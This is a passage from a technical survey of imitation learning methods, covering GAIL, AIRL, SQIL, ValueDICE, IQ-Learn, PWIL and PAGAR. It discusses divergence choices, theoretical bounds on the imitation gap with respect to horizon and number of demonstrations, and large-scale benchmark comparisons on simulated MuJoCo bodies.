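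The *forward* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\Vert\rho_\pi)$ grows without limit as the learner's probability of doing something the expert does falls to zero. Minimising it produces a wide curve that covers both routes and peaks at the lamp. The *reverse* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\Vert\rho_E)$ grows without limit when the learner does things the expert never does, so minimising it produces a narrow curve on one side. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed $\log 2$ and penalises both errors less severely. The curve that minimises it depends on how far apart the two routes are.

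Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, found that both cloning and GAIL often average between distinct behaviours. They recommend the reverse divergence because imitating any one of the expert's behaviours is enough for many tasks. It isn't enough when the policy must reproduce the variety of behaviours, as in traffic simulation. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead classify GAIL as closer than cloning to settling on one behaviour.

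They also asked whether this tendency explains why adversarial methods beat cloning. Cloning minimises a forward divergence between action probabilities, but only in the states the expert visited. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL, an adversarial method that minimises the forward divergence over states and actions together, and compared it with one that minimises the reverse. Both did far better than cloning on four simulated bodies. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, the two methods scored 7,924 and 8,043, while cloning scored −62. The researchers concluded that the advantage comes from matching the expert's states, not from the direction of the divergence.

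The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest. The demonstrations kept only every 20th step, which Li and colleagues identified as a handicap for cloning in the 2016 tests. There is also a problem with FAIRL's reward, $-u\log u$. Its average under the current policy equals minus the forward divergence, but a policy step treats the reward as fixed, so the step doesn't follow the gradient of that divergence. A reward of $u$ does, and it is the one that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) list for the forward divergence in *IQ-Learn*. In the two-action example, FAIRL's reward would be −0.75 for A and 0.37 for B, which would move a learner that chooses A 50% of the time further from the expert's 80%. Why FAIRL worked so well on the simulated bodies is unclear. Ghasemipour and colleagues also left open whether settling on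 one behaviour helps, because the benchmark experts weren't chosen for having several distinct ways of moving.

Garg and colleagues ran a small comparison of divergences on a simulated lunar lander, using one demonstration. The Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared divergences performed about equally, and a Kullback-Leibler divergence did worse.

### A discriminator that leaves a reward behind

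GAIL's final discriminator is useless as a reward. Fu and colleagues avoided this in *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Training the discriminator $D$ adjusts only $f$. Its other term, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the policy's probability of choosing the action, which the program can compute. The policy trains on $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, or $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

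At the ideal end point, $D$ is still one half everywhere, but this now requires $\exp f$ to equal the expert's action probability, so $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. In the two-action example, $f$ reproduces the gap of 1.39 that maximum causal entropy IRL infers, so a new learner could train on $f$ from scratch.

Finn and colleagues had proposed a discriminator of this form for whole trajectories. Discriminators that score whole trajectories overfit easily, so when Fu and colleagues implemented this one, it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks. They fixed this by scoring single steps instead.

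But $\log\pi_E$ is a reward for doing what the expert did, and it is only as good as the expert's actions are in the new setting. If the arm gets a stronger motor, $f$ still favours the old commands. AIRL's second version therefore splits $f$ into parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The last two terms have the form of reward shaping and can absorb whatever depends on where an action led, which leaves $g$ as a reward for being in a state. Because $g$ doesn't take the action as an input, it can't encode which actions the expert took.

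Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, under several conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, and the environment must be deterministic. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all states. The proof also assumes that the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense and that training reaches its optimum. The state-only condition rules out many rewards, including those that penalise wasted energy or violent commands, because such penalties depend on actions. It can't simply be dropped, because the paper also proves that a learned reward must depend only on the state to produce the right behaviour under every possible dynamics.

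The tests support part of the claim. In randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it remained optimal after the researchers changed the effects of the actions. The version that also used actions did only slightly better than random in the changed environments. In a small maze, a new policy trained on the state-only reward reached the goal after the researchers moved a wall, while policies trained on other learned rewards took the old, blocked path.

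In the hardest test, the researchers learned a reward from demonstrations of a healthy four-legged Ant running, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The altered Ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The new policy scored 130, against 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy that GAIL had trained on the healthy body scored −59 on the altered body.

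That is good evidence that the reward transferred some information about the goal, but not that AIRL had recovered the whole reward. The comparison with GAIL was also uneven, because the AIRL policy could train in the altered body and the GAIL policy could not.

The state-only version of AIRL, whose rewards transfer, imitates less well than the version that includes actions. On ordinary imitation, AIRL with actions scored close to GAIL, with 1,840 to GAIL's 1,643 on HalfCheetah and 1,239 to 1,359 on Ant. The state-only version scored 892 on HalfCheetah. Later work still treats transfer as a problem to solve. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies which environment dynamics allow it and proposes a hybrid training scheme, while *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the condition that the true reward depends only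 on the state.

### SQIL: two constants

AIRL still needs a discriminator and a policy that train against each other. Several methods replace one or both with a value function. As before, $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, but it now includes the entropy bonuses for later steps. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the value of a state is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Since $Q$ is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state,

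$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Anyone who has $Q$ can therefore read off a policy, and anyone who also knows how the environment responds can read off a reward.

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) is the simplest of these methods. Reddy and colleagues give each of the expert's steps a reward of 1 and each of the learner's steps a reward of 0, and store both in a *replay buffer*, from which the algorithm draws its training examples. The algorithm then fits $Q$ by ordinary reinforcement learning, drawing half its examples from the expert and half from the learner. An action that leads back to the expert's states gets a high $Q$ even if the expert never took it, because value spreads backward from the steps with a reward of 1.

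SQIL needs environment interaction and demonstrations that include the actions, but it is simple and avoids training a discriminator on images. In a car racing game played from pixels, SQIL and cloning both drove about as well as the expert from the normal start, while a version of GAIL did no better than random. The researchers then started the car at a right angle to the track, which no demonstration showed. SQIL scored 375 to the expert's 480, and cloning scored −45 because it tended to drive straight into the grass.

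In return, SQIL gives up GAIL's theoretical support, since Reddy and colleagues had no proof that it matches the expert's occupancy measure. They derived it as an approximation to cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied rewards. But SQIL landed a simulated spacecraft from unfamiliar positions 89% of the time, compared with 66% for the penalised cloning, so the derivation doesn't fully explain SQIL's performance. Garg and colleagues found that SQIL was not competitive on the MuJoCo bodies with a single demonstration.

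SQIL also resembles GAIL, even though its rewards are constants. The same action in the same state can receive a reward of 1 in the expert's data and 0 in the learner's. Averaged over equal samples of both, its reward is $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_B)$, where $\rho_B$ is its frequency in the learner's stored experience. This is the formula for GAIL's best discriminator, except that $\rho_B$ reflects a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. As the learner improves, the average reward for expert behaviour falls toward one half, and Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the error in $Q$ has levelled off.

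### ValueDICE: imitation from stored data

ValueDICE, the algorithm that *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* introduced, attacks GAIL's appetite for fresh interaction. It starts from another way of writing the reverse divergence:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\Vert\rho_E)=\min_x\;\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[x(s,a)].$$

The function $x$ acts as a discriminator, and the second average is the expensive part, since it requires new data from every new policy. The trick is to replace $x(s,a)$ with $\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, where $a'$ is the learner's next action. Along a trajectory, each later $\nu$ then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the start:

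$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

The training objective now uses only the expert's recorded steps and a set of starting states, so in principle the learner needs no environment interaction, although the main experiments mixed in some of its own experience with a weight of 0.1. The method learns a policy and $\nu$, a value function for the reward $\log u$ with the sign flipped. It has no separate reinforcement learning step, but it still has two players, one maximising and one minimising.

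With one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a version of GAIL that reuses stored experience, on every task except Walker. It also beat behavioral cloning when trained without interacting with the environment, though again on demonstrations with gaps.

This saving requires a more delicate objective. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object that small batches of data give a biased estimate of its gradient, because the objective takes the logarithm of an average. The ValueDICE paper acknowledged this bias and found that it did little harm. They also object that mixing in the learner's experience changes the problem. The reply in the original paper is that matching the expert exactly remains the best solution, which is true but doesn't cover a learner that falls short of an exact match. Their third objection is that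 the cancellation assumes data that practical training rarely supplies. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from policies trained by different algorithms, and found that ValueDICE was sensitive to the source of the demonstrations and sometimes failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

### IQ-Learn: one function instead of two players

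Garg and colleagues removed the second player. They had the side that picks the reward in inverse reinforcement learning pick $Q$ instead, so that the best policy follows from a formula and needs no training. Their algorithm, IQ-Learn, therefore has one function to learn:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],\qquad \phi(x)=x-\frac{x^2}{4\alpha}.$$

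The expression inside $\phi$ is the reward that $Q$ implies. The first term raises this reward on the expert's steps, and the square stops it from growing without limit. The second term holds down the value of the starting states, which is the most any policy could earn. Together, the terms favor a reward under which the expert earns a lot and the best other policy earns little. This choice of $\phi$ corresponds to the chi-squared divergence, $\sum(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)^2/\rho_E$, scaled by a constant.

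The objective is concave in $Q$, so it has a single peak. This is guaranteed only when $Q$ is stored as a table of values, not when the objective is optimized over the weights of a neural network. With continuous actions, computing $V$ exactly may be impossible, and the algorithm then has to train a separate policy network. Training that network moves the objective in a consistent direction instead of working against $Q$.

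IQ-Learn can run on demonstrations alone or with environment interaction, and a variant does not need the expert's actions. With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on all the MuJoCo bodies. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert, 645 for ValueDICE and 233 for GAIL. The Humanoid result may be less impressive than it looks, because Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) say in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* that a score of about 5,000 on this task corresponds to standing.

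On Hopper, the reward recovered from $Q$ had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. This was measured on the same body that supplied the demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether the reward transfers to another body. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics.

### PWIL: a reward from distances

PWIL, a method by Dadashi and colleagues, replaces the discriminator with the *Wasserstein distance*, the work needed to turn one distribution into another. If each of the learner's steps is a pile of earth and each of the expert's recorded steps is a hole, the work is the amount of earth times the distance it has to travel.

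The matching with the smallest total distance depends on the whole trajectory, which is known only at the end, so PWIL matches each step to the nearest expert data point still available. Suppose the expert's recordings contain elbow angles of 10 and 20 degrees, and the learner visits 14 and then 9. The greedy rule pairs 14 with 10, which leaves 20 for 9, for a total of 15 degrees. The best matching would have totaled 7. The greedy total is never below the smallest possible total, and in the experiments it stayed close to it. The reward at each step is a decreasing function of the distance matched at that step.

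It is essential to limit how much of the learner's behaviour can be matched to each recorded step. When the researchers removed this limit, the learner could linger near one recorded step, and scores fell sharply on three of the bodies tested.

PWIL learns only a policy and its value function. It needs demonstrations and interaction with the environment. A variant that doesn't use the expert's actions also worked to some degree on every body tested. Dadashi and colleagues report that PWIL was the first method to make Humanoid run from one demonstration, with scores above 7,000 after 2.5 million steps. DAC learned faster on three of the other bodies.

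PWIL does, however, need a good measure of distance. The standard version scales each measured quantity by how much it varies in the demonstrations. Without that scaling, performance dropped significantly on every task but Hopper. Pixels have no natural measure of distance. For a door-opening task, the researchers therefore first trained a network to align 25 videos of human demonstrations, then measured distance in the network's output. The simulated hand learned to open the door consistently.

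### Whether the reward is gone

The ValueDICE paper describes its method as free of explicit rewards, and Reddy and colleagues say that SQIL doesn't learn a reward function. Garg and colleagues use a very similar value function but present the reward it implies as a benefit. They prove that for a fixed policy and environment, each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward.

However, finding a reward in a method proves very little, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ when the objective includes an entropy bonus. This is true even of a cloned policy, which was trained without a reward. A more informative test is whether someone could extract the reward and train another agent on it.

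By that standard, ValueDICE is in the same position as GAIL, because $\log u$ is zero everywhere and $\nu$ becomes constant when the learner matches the expert. SQIL's labels are constants, but the effective reward for a given action depends on the learner's past behaviour. IQ-Learn's $Q$ can't become constant, because the policy is computed from it, but the reward it yields is specific to the environment where it was learned. Of these, only AIRL's $g$ is designed to remain valid when the environment changes, and it does so under narrow conditions.

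PWIL is a special case because its reward is fixed before training starts. A second learner could therefore train on it from scratch, although the reward for a step depends on which parts of the demonstrations earlier steps have already been matched to. It is close to a hand-written reward, because the designer determines it by choosing the distance measure. It measures only closeness to the recordings, so it doesn't reflect whether the tower is standing.

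### A reward can fit the demonstrations and miss the task

Even a reward that someone can extract and reuse may be the wrong one. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate fitting the data from fitting the task. They define a task by which policies are acceptable, and call a reward *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher on it than every unacceptable one. Demonstrations alone can't establish this. Suppose two candidate rewards score three block-stacking policies as follows:

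| Policy | Acceptable | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's | yes | 10 | 10 |
| Slow but sound stacking | yes | 5 | 9 |
| Holding the blocks in the air | no | 9 | 2 |

Both rewards rank the expert first, so both fit the demonstrations. A learner that can't quite reproduce the expert will do better on Reward 1 by holding the blocks in the air. Zhou and Li prove that with only a few demonstrations, the best policy for the inferred reward can, with high probability, fall far short on the expert's own reward.

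Their remedy, PAGAR, keeps a whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations reasonably well. It trains the policy to minimise its worst *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score on the same reward:

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in R}\Big[\max_{\pi'}U_r(\pi')-U_r(\pi)\Big],$$

where $U_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total under reward $r$, and $R$ is the set. In the example, slow stacking has a worst regret of 5 and holding the blocks in the air has one of 8, so the learner stacks. This brings back the adversarial game that IQ-Learn and PWIL had removed, with an extra policy to estimate the best possible score.

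In Zhou and Li's experiments, PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and in changed environments. This is indirect evidence that misaligned rewards had held the other methods back. The proofs make the problem hard to dispute, but PAGAR's guarantee holds only if the set of rewards contains a task-aligned one. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting its size according to how well the learned policy turns out, so someone has to judge whether the policy does the task.

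## What theory says about demonstrations, horizon and interaction

Whichever divergence a method uses, theorists measure its performance by the *imitation gap*, the expert's average total reward minus the learner's. This gap depends on the number of demonstrations and the amount of practice. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, where $T$ is the *horizon*, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward is at most $T$.

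### The square and the straight line

Take a cloned policy that errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps as long as it stays among the expert's states. In the worst case it is lost after its first error and earns nothing more. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the losses according to when that first error happens:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{T,\ \epsilon T^2\}.$$

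For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the sum is 37 points, while the bound on the right is 100, which guarantees nothing. The effect of the square is easier to see at a lower error rate. At 0.1%, the policy loses 4.9 points in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, almost four times as much, because doubling the length doubles both the opportunities for error and the number of steps that can be lost after one.

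If the learner matches occupancy measures instead, the most reward it can lose grows linearly with the horizon $T$, because an episode's total reward is $T$ times the average reward over the states and actions visited. If 1% of the learner's visits are misplaced relative to the expert's, it can lose at most 1 point out of 100.

But the two 1% figures measure different things. Cloning's error rate is measured on states the expert visits, whereas the occupancy mismatch already includes the states the learner reaches. The cloned policy that loses 37 points has an occupancy mismatch of 37%. So the linear bound doesn't mean that a 1% mismatch is easy to achieve.

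For GAIL, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the bound

$$|V^{\pi_E}-V^{\pi}|\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the discounted total reward of policy $\pi$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step, and $D_{JS}$ is now the average of the two Kullback-Leibler terms rather than their sum. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the horizon, and is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. With rewards of at most 1, a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 28 points. Guaranteeing a gap of 1 point takes a divergence of about 0.0000125, and GAIL has to interact with the environment to get there.

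In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) prove a corresponding bound for cloning that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and give an example in which it can't be improved. They add that this doesn't make GAIL better overall.

### The discriminator has to be able to see the task

The bound for GAIL assumes a perfect discriminator. Xu, Li and Yu also analysed one restricted to a class $\mathcal{D}$ of networks and trained on a finite sample:

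$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{policy error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{training error}\big).$$

The policy error is the mismatch that remains for the best available policy. The estimation error falls with more data and rises with the richness of the class. The training error is how far training stopped short of the best policy. The theorem requires that some combination of discriminators reproduce the true reward $r$, and the factor $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}$ measures how large that combination must be.

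A richer discriminator class therefore makes $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}$ smaller and the estimation error larger. At the simplest extreme, a discriminator that gives every input the same score cannot distinguish any two policies, however bad one of them is. In tests on simulated bodies, a moderate penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output worked better than no penalty or a very strong one.

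For a block-stacking arm with a camera, the theorem requires that some combination of the scores a network can compute from the image measures whether the tower is standing. Checking this requires already having the reward. The theorem also treats the training error as an input, so it doesn't show whether the two networks ever reach a good policy.

### What recordings can't supply

Methods other than cloning can also have errors that grow with the square of the horizon $T$. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any method with only $N$ recorded episodes, there is a task with $S$ states where the gap to the expert is at least of order $ST^2/N$. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do in states missing from the recordings, or where each action leads from there. The result holds even if the learner can practise for $N$ episodes and ask the expert for the right action along the way,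 as in DAgger. In the worst case, then, cloning is as good as any method that uses this data.

Knowing how the environment responds does help. When the expert is deterministic, the algorithm Mimic-MD copies its actions in the recorded states and chooses actions elsewhere so that the learner's visits match the expert's. Its gap is at most of the order of $\min\{T\sqrt{S/N},\ ST^{3/2}/N\}$, and no method can guarantee a gap below about $ST/N$, even with this knowledge. With 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, Mimic-MD guarantees a gap of at most 10 points. The best possible guarantee is no lower than 100 points without knowledge of the environment and 1 point with it.

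This is a good formal argument for practice, since a learner can discover things by acting that the demonstrations don't show. But Mimic-MD is given a complete and exact description of the environment, so its guarantee doesn't cover a learner that has to work out how the environment behaves.

### Cloning without the square

In 2024 the case against cloning became weaker. The older analysis counted wrong actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the log loss, cloning's usual training objective. For a deterministic expert, they proved that

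$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{N},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies.

The proof uses the fact that minimising the log loss fits the probabilities of entire trajectories. The chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode therefore falls as $\log|\Pi|/N$. A departure loses at most $R$ in that episode, so a learner that departs in 1% of episodes, rather than at 1% of steps, loses at most 1% of $R$ on average.

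If $R$ equals $T$, this bound grows linearly in $T$ as long as $\log|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with $T$. That condition holds when one network chooses the action at every step, as in nearly all practical work. If the policy has a separate rule for each time step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the bound becomes quadratic. The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues applies to policies of this kind, so the two results are compatible.

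Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking body and the Atari game BeamRider. After they put total rewards on a common scale, cloning's gap didn't grow as the episodes got longer. They also built a two-state task where no method can guarantee a gap below the order of $T/N$, even with practice, expert advice and known dynamics. So adversarial imitation can't, in general, improve on linear growth in $T$ either.

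Their result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. It also weakens when that policy is stochastic, because the gap can then be as large as $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$, and the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap again grows with $T^2$. A matching lower bound shows that practice in the environment doesn't remove this growth in the worst case.

Continuous actions are a more serious exception. A learner almost never applies exactly the same torque as the expert, so counting the episodes in which it never departs from the expert is of little use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the expert and the learner are both simple policies, the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that seem well behaved. A deviation that grows by 10% a step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. In unstable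 systems, no method can avoid exponential growth without interaction.

More elaborate policies can reduce the problem, and cloning avoids it if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough. Pomerleau added such variety artificially by shifting the camera images. For robots, these results are a stronger argument for interaction with the environment than the older quadratic bound was, though they don't show that a discriminator is the best way to use that interaction.

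One theorem comes closer to explaining GAIL's success with very few demonstrations. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a version that minimises the *total variation distance*, the share of visits that are misplaced. On a class of tasks modelled on walking and running, its gap is of the order of $\min\{1,\sqrt{S/N}\}$. The learner therefore loses at most about one step's worth of reward, however long the episode and however few the demonstrations. The proof relies on how choices at different steps constrain one another. The result applies only to that idealised class of tasks, and to a distance that GAIL doesn't use.

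### When rewards are simpler than policies

If the horizon doesn't explain the advantage of adversarial imitation over cloning, something else must. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) examines the game that GAIL started from, played between reward and policy with an entropy bonus. With unlimited data, the game has the same solution as cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for one of the allowed rewards. In a deterministic environment, the same holds for finite data.

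In such an environment, all the statistical benefit of adversarial imitation comes from restricting which rewards are allowed. Searching over rewards needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when a few numbers can describe what the expert wants but its actions are complicated, and more when the actions follow a simple rule that no allowed reward explains.

For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ fixed features, they also proved that the excess Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories falls as $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ in earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning. The theorem holds even if no allowed reward explains the expert perfectly. It assumes a known environment and fixed features, whereas a neural discriminator changes its features throughout training. For environments with random outcomes, it remains open whether any algorithm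 is both statistically optimal and feasible to compute.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the assumption of a known environment. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, learns a model of the environment from practice, keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and plans with the most favourable of them. A separate procedure updates the reward. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, reaching a gap of $g$ takes roughly

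$$N\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log|\mathcal R|}{g^2}\ \text{demonstrations and}\quad K\approx\frac{\sigma^2\, d_E\log|\mathcal P|}{g^2}\ \text{practice episodes.}$$

$|\mathcal R|$ and $|\mathcal P|$ are the numbers of candidate rewards and models, and $d_E$ measures how often new experience can contradict a model that fitted all earlier experience. "Second-order" refers to the variances of the total reward, $\sigma_E^2$ for the expert and $\sigma^2$ for the most variable policy considered. Neither number grows with the horizon, except through logarithmic factors.

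The matching figure for cloning a stochastic expert has $\log|\Pi|$ in place of $\log|\mathcal R|$. With only one candidate reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. When the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy, cloning can need fewer demonstrations than MB-AIL, on the order of $1/g$ rather than $1/g^2$, because noise affects which states appear in the recordings but not what the expert does in them.

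The proof assumes that the true reward and dynamics are among the candidates and that every planning problem is solved exactly. It also needs a small reward class, and the class of image discriminators isn't obviously small. For a network with a million weights, $\log|\mathcal R|$ is at least on the order of a million. With a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 0.25, the formula then gives about 25 million demonstrations. If such a network works with a few dozen demonstrations, the reason is how it represents images and how it was trained, which the formula doesn't include.

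To show that rewards are simpler than policies, Li, Zhou and Zhang shrank the reward and policy networks in turn on the Walker task. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced the score from 4,170 to 705. This is weak evidence, because Ho and Ermon's policies learned to walk with 100 units per layer, so the drop probably reflects how this particular algorithm trains.

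They also proved a lower bound on practice on the order of $\sigma^2\log^2|\mathcal P|\,e^{-N}/g^2$ episodes. The factor $e^{-N}$ is 0.00005 at ten demonstrations, so the bound is informative only when demonstrations are extremely scarce. Practice is harder to avoid if the recordings lack the expert's actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) considers learners that see only features of the expert's behaviour, in environments with linear structure. These learners need on the order of $1/g^2$ interactions even if they know the expert's average features exactly.

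### Faster rates for a penalised game

A rate of $1/g^2$ means that halving the gap takes four times the data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtained a rate of $1/g$ for both demonstrations and practice, even when the expert is stochastic. Their algorithm penalizes the policy for straying from a reference policy and penalizes the reward by the square of its size. These penalties make the objective curve like a bowl, so a small error near the bottom raises it only by the square of that error. An estimation error of $1/\sqrt N$ therefore adds only about $1/N$ to the gap.

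The guarantee applies to the gap in the penalised game, with the penalties held fixed. It doesn't imply the same rate for the ordinary imitation gap, so it doesn't contradict the lower bounds on that gap. Weakening the policy penalty brings the two games closer but requires more practice episodes. One term in the number required grows as $T^5$, which is ten billion when $T$ is 100 steps. The proof also assumes that the value function class can represent the exact result of every planning step.

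The theorem bounds only the two players' average performance over $K$ rounds, so the players may never converge. The algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. In the earlier example of an expert who chooses A 80% of the time, a learner that always chose A in four rounds out of five and always chose B in the fifth would match the expert on average without converging. MB-AIL's guarantee has the same form. Practitioners usually keep the last network or the best one, and neither theorem covers those choices.

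### Pretraining the reward too

Ho and Ermon hoped that starting GAIL from a cloned policy would speed up learning, but in later experiments it mostly did not. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They split the gap into parts, including one due to the initial policy and one due to the initial reward. Cloning reduces the policy part, but training on a randomly initialised reward can immediately move the policy away from what it has learned.

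Their remedy, CoPT-AIL, gets a starting reward from the same cloned policy. If the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, then

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s),$$

where $V$ includes the entropy bonus. The right-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping term, which doesn't affect the differences between policies that the game depends on. The algorithm therefore starts with $\log\pi_{BC}(a\mid s)$ as its reward, where $\pi_{BC}$ is the cloned policy, and updates policy and reward separately from there.

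In the theorem, the part of the gap due to the initial reward shrinks to the order of $C\,S A\,T^2/(KN)$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $K$ the number of training rounds. The constant $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of the cloned policy's visit frequency to the expert's. It is infinite if the cloned policy ever reaches a state that the expert never visits, which is the drift that makes cloning fail, so the guarantee is strongest where cloning was already fairly safe. The theorem covers only finite tables of states and actions. It also assumes exact action values in every round, so the bound is stated in training rounds rather than environment steps.

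The experiments suggest the idea works outside those conditions. On eight simulated control tasks with compact observations, starting from a cloned policy alone was about as slow as starting from scratch, and less stable on some tasks. Starting with both the policy and the reward was faster and more stable.

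## Tests on simulated bodies with compact observations

Researchers who introduce an imitation method usually compare it with other methods that they set up and tuned themselves. A new divergence can then look better only because they chose its learning rate more carefully. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tried to separate such effects by writing one program that covered most of the adversarial methods of the time and training more than 500,000 agents with it.

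### Half a million agents

The program had more than 50 adjustable settings, from the reward formula to the number of units in each network. Five of the ten tasks used MuJoCo bodies from the 2016 tests: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. The other five used a simulated hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer in a nail. Trained policies supplied the demonstrations for eight tasks, and people supplied them for the other two, which were second versions of the door and hammer tasks. Each task had 11 demonstrations, thinned to every 20th step.

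The researchers drew all of each agent's settings at random, so every reward formula appeared alongside thousands of combinations of the other settings. An agent's score was its average performance over all of training, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. They compared two options by the 95th percentile score of the agents trained with each, which is roughly the best score someone could expect after trying 13 random settings.

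The first round, of more than 120,000 agents, shows how much depended on the settings. These are the scores at the end of training:

| Task | Better than 90% of settings | Better than 95% | Better than 99% | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Walker | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

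About one setting in ten matched the expert on Hopper, but fewer than one in a hundred did on Humanoid. The researchers then dropped the clearly poor options and trained more than 250,000 further agents, from which they drew most of their conclusions. They chose the good settings using the environment's true reward, which someone with only demonstrations doesn't have. The best scores therefore show what the method can do once good settings are known, and finding those settings may be the main difficulty.

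Rescaling each observed quantity to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 had one of the largest effects, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. It often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm.

### A reward for staying alive

A Hopper episode ends when the body falls. Suppose the discriminator outputs one half for every input. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is then 0.69 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a body that falls after 20 steps collects a discounted return of 12.6, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 69.3. Reinforcement learning will therefore teach the body to stay upright, although the reward contains no information about the expert. The result looks like imitation because the expert also stays upright.

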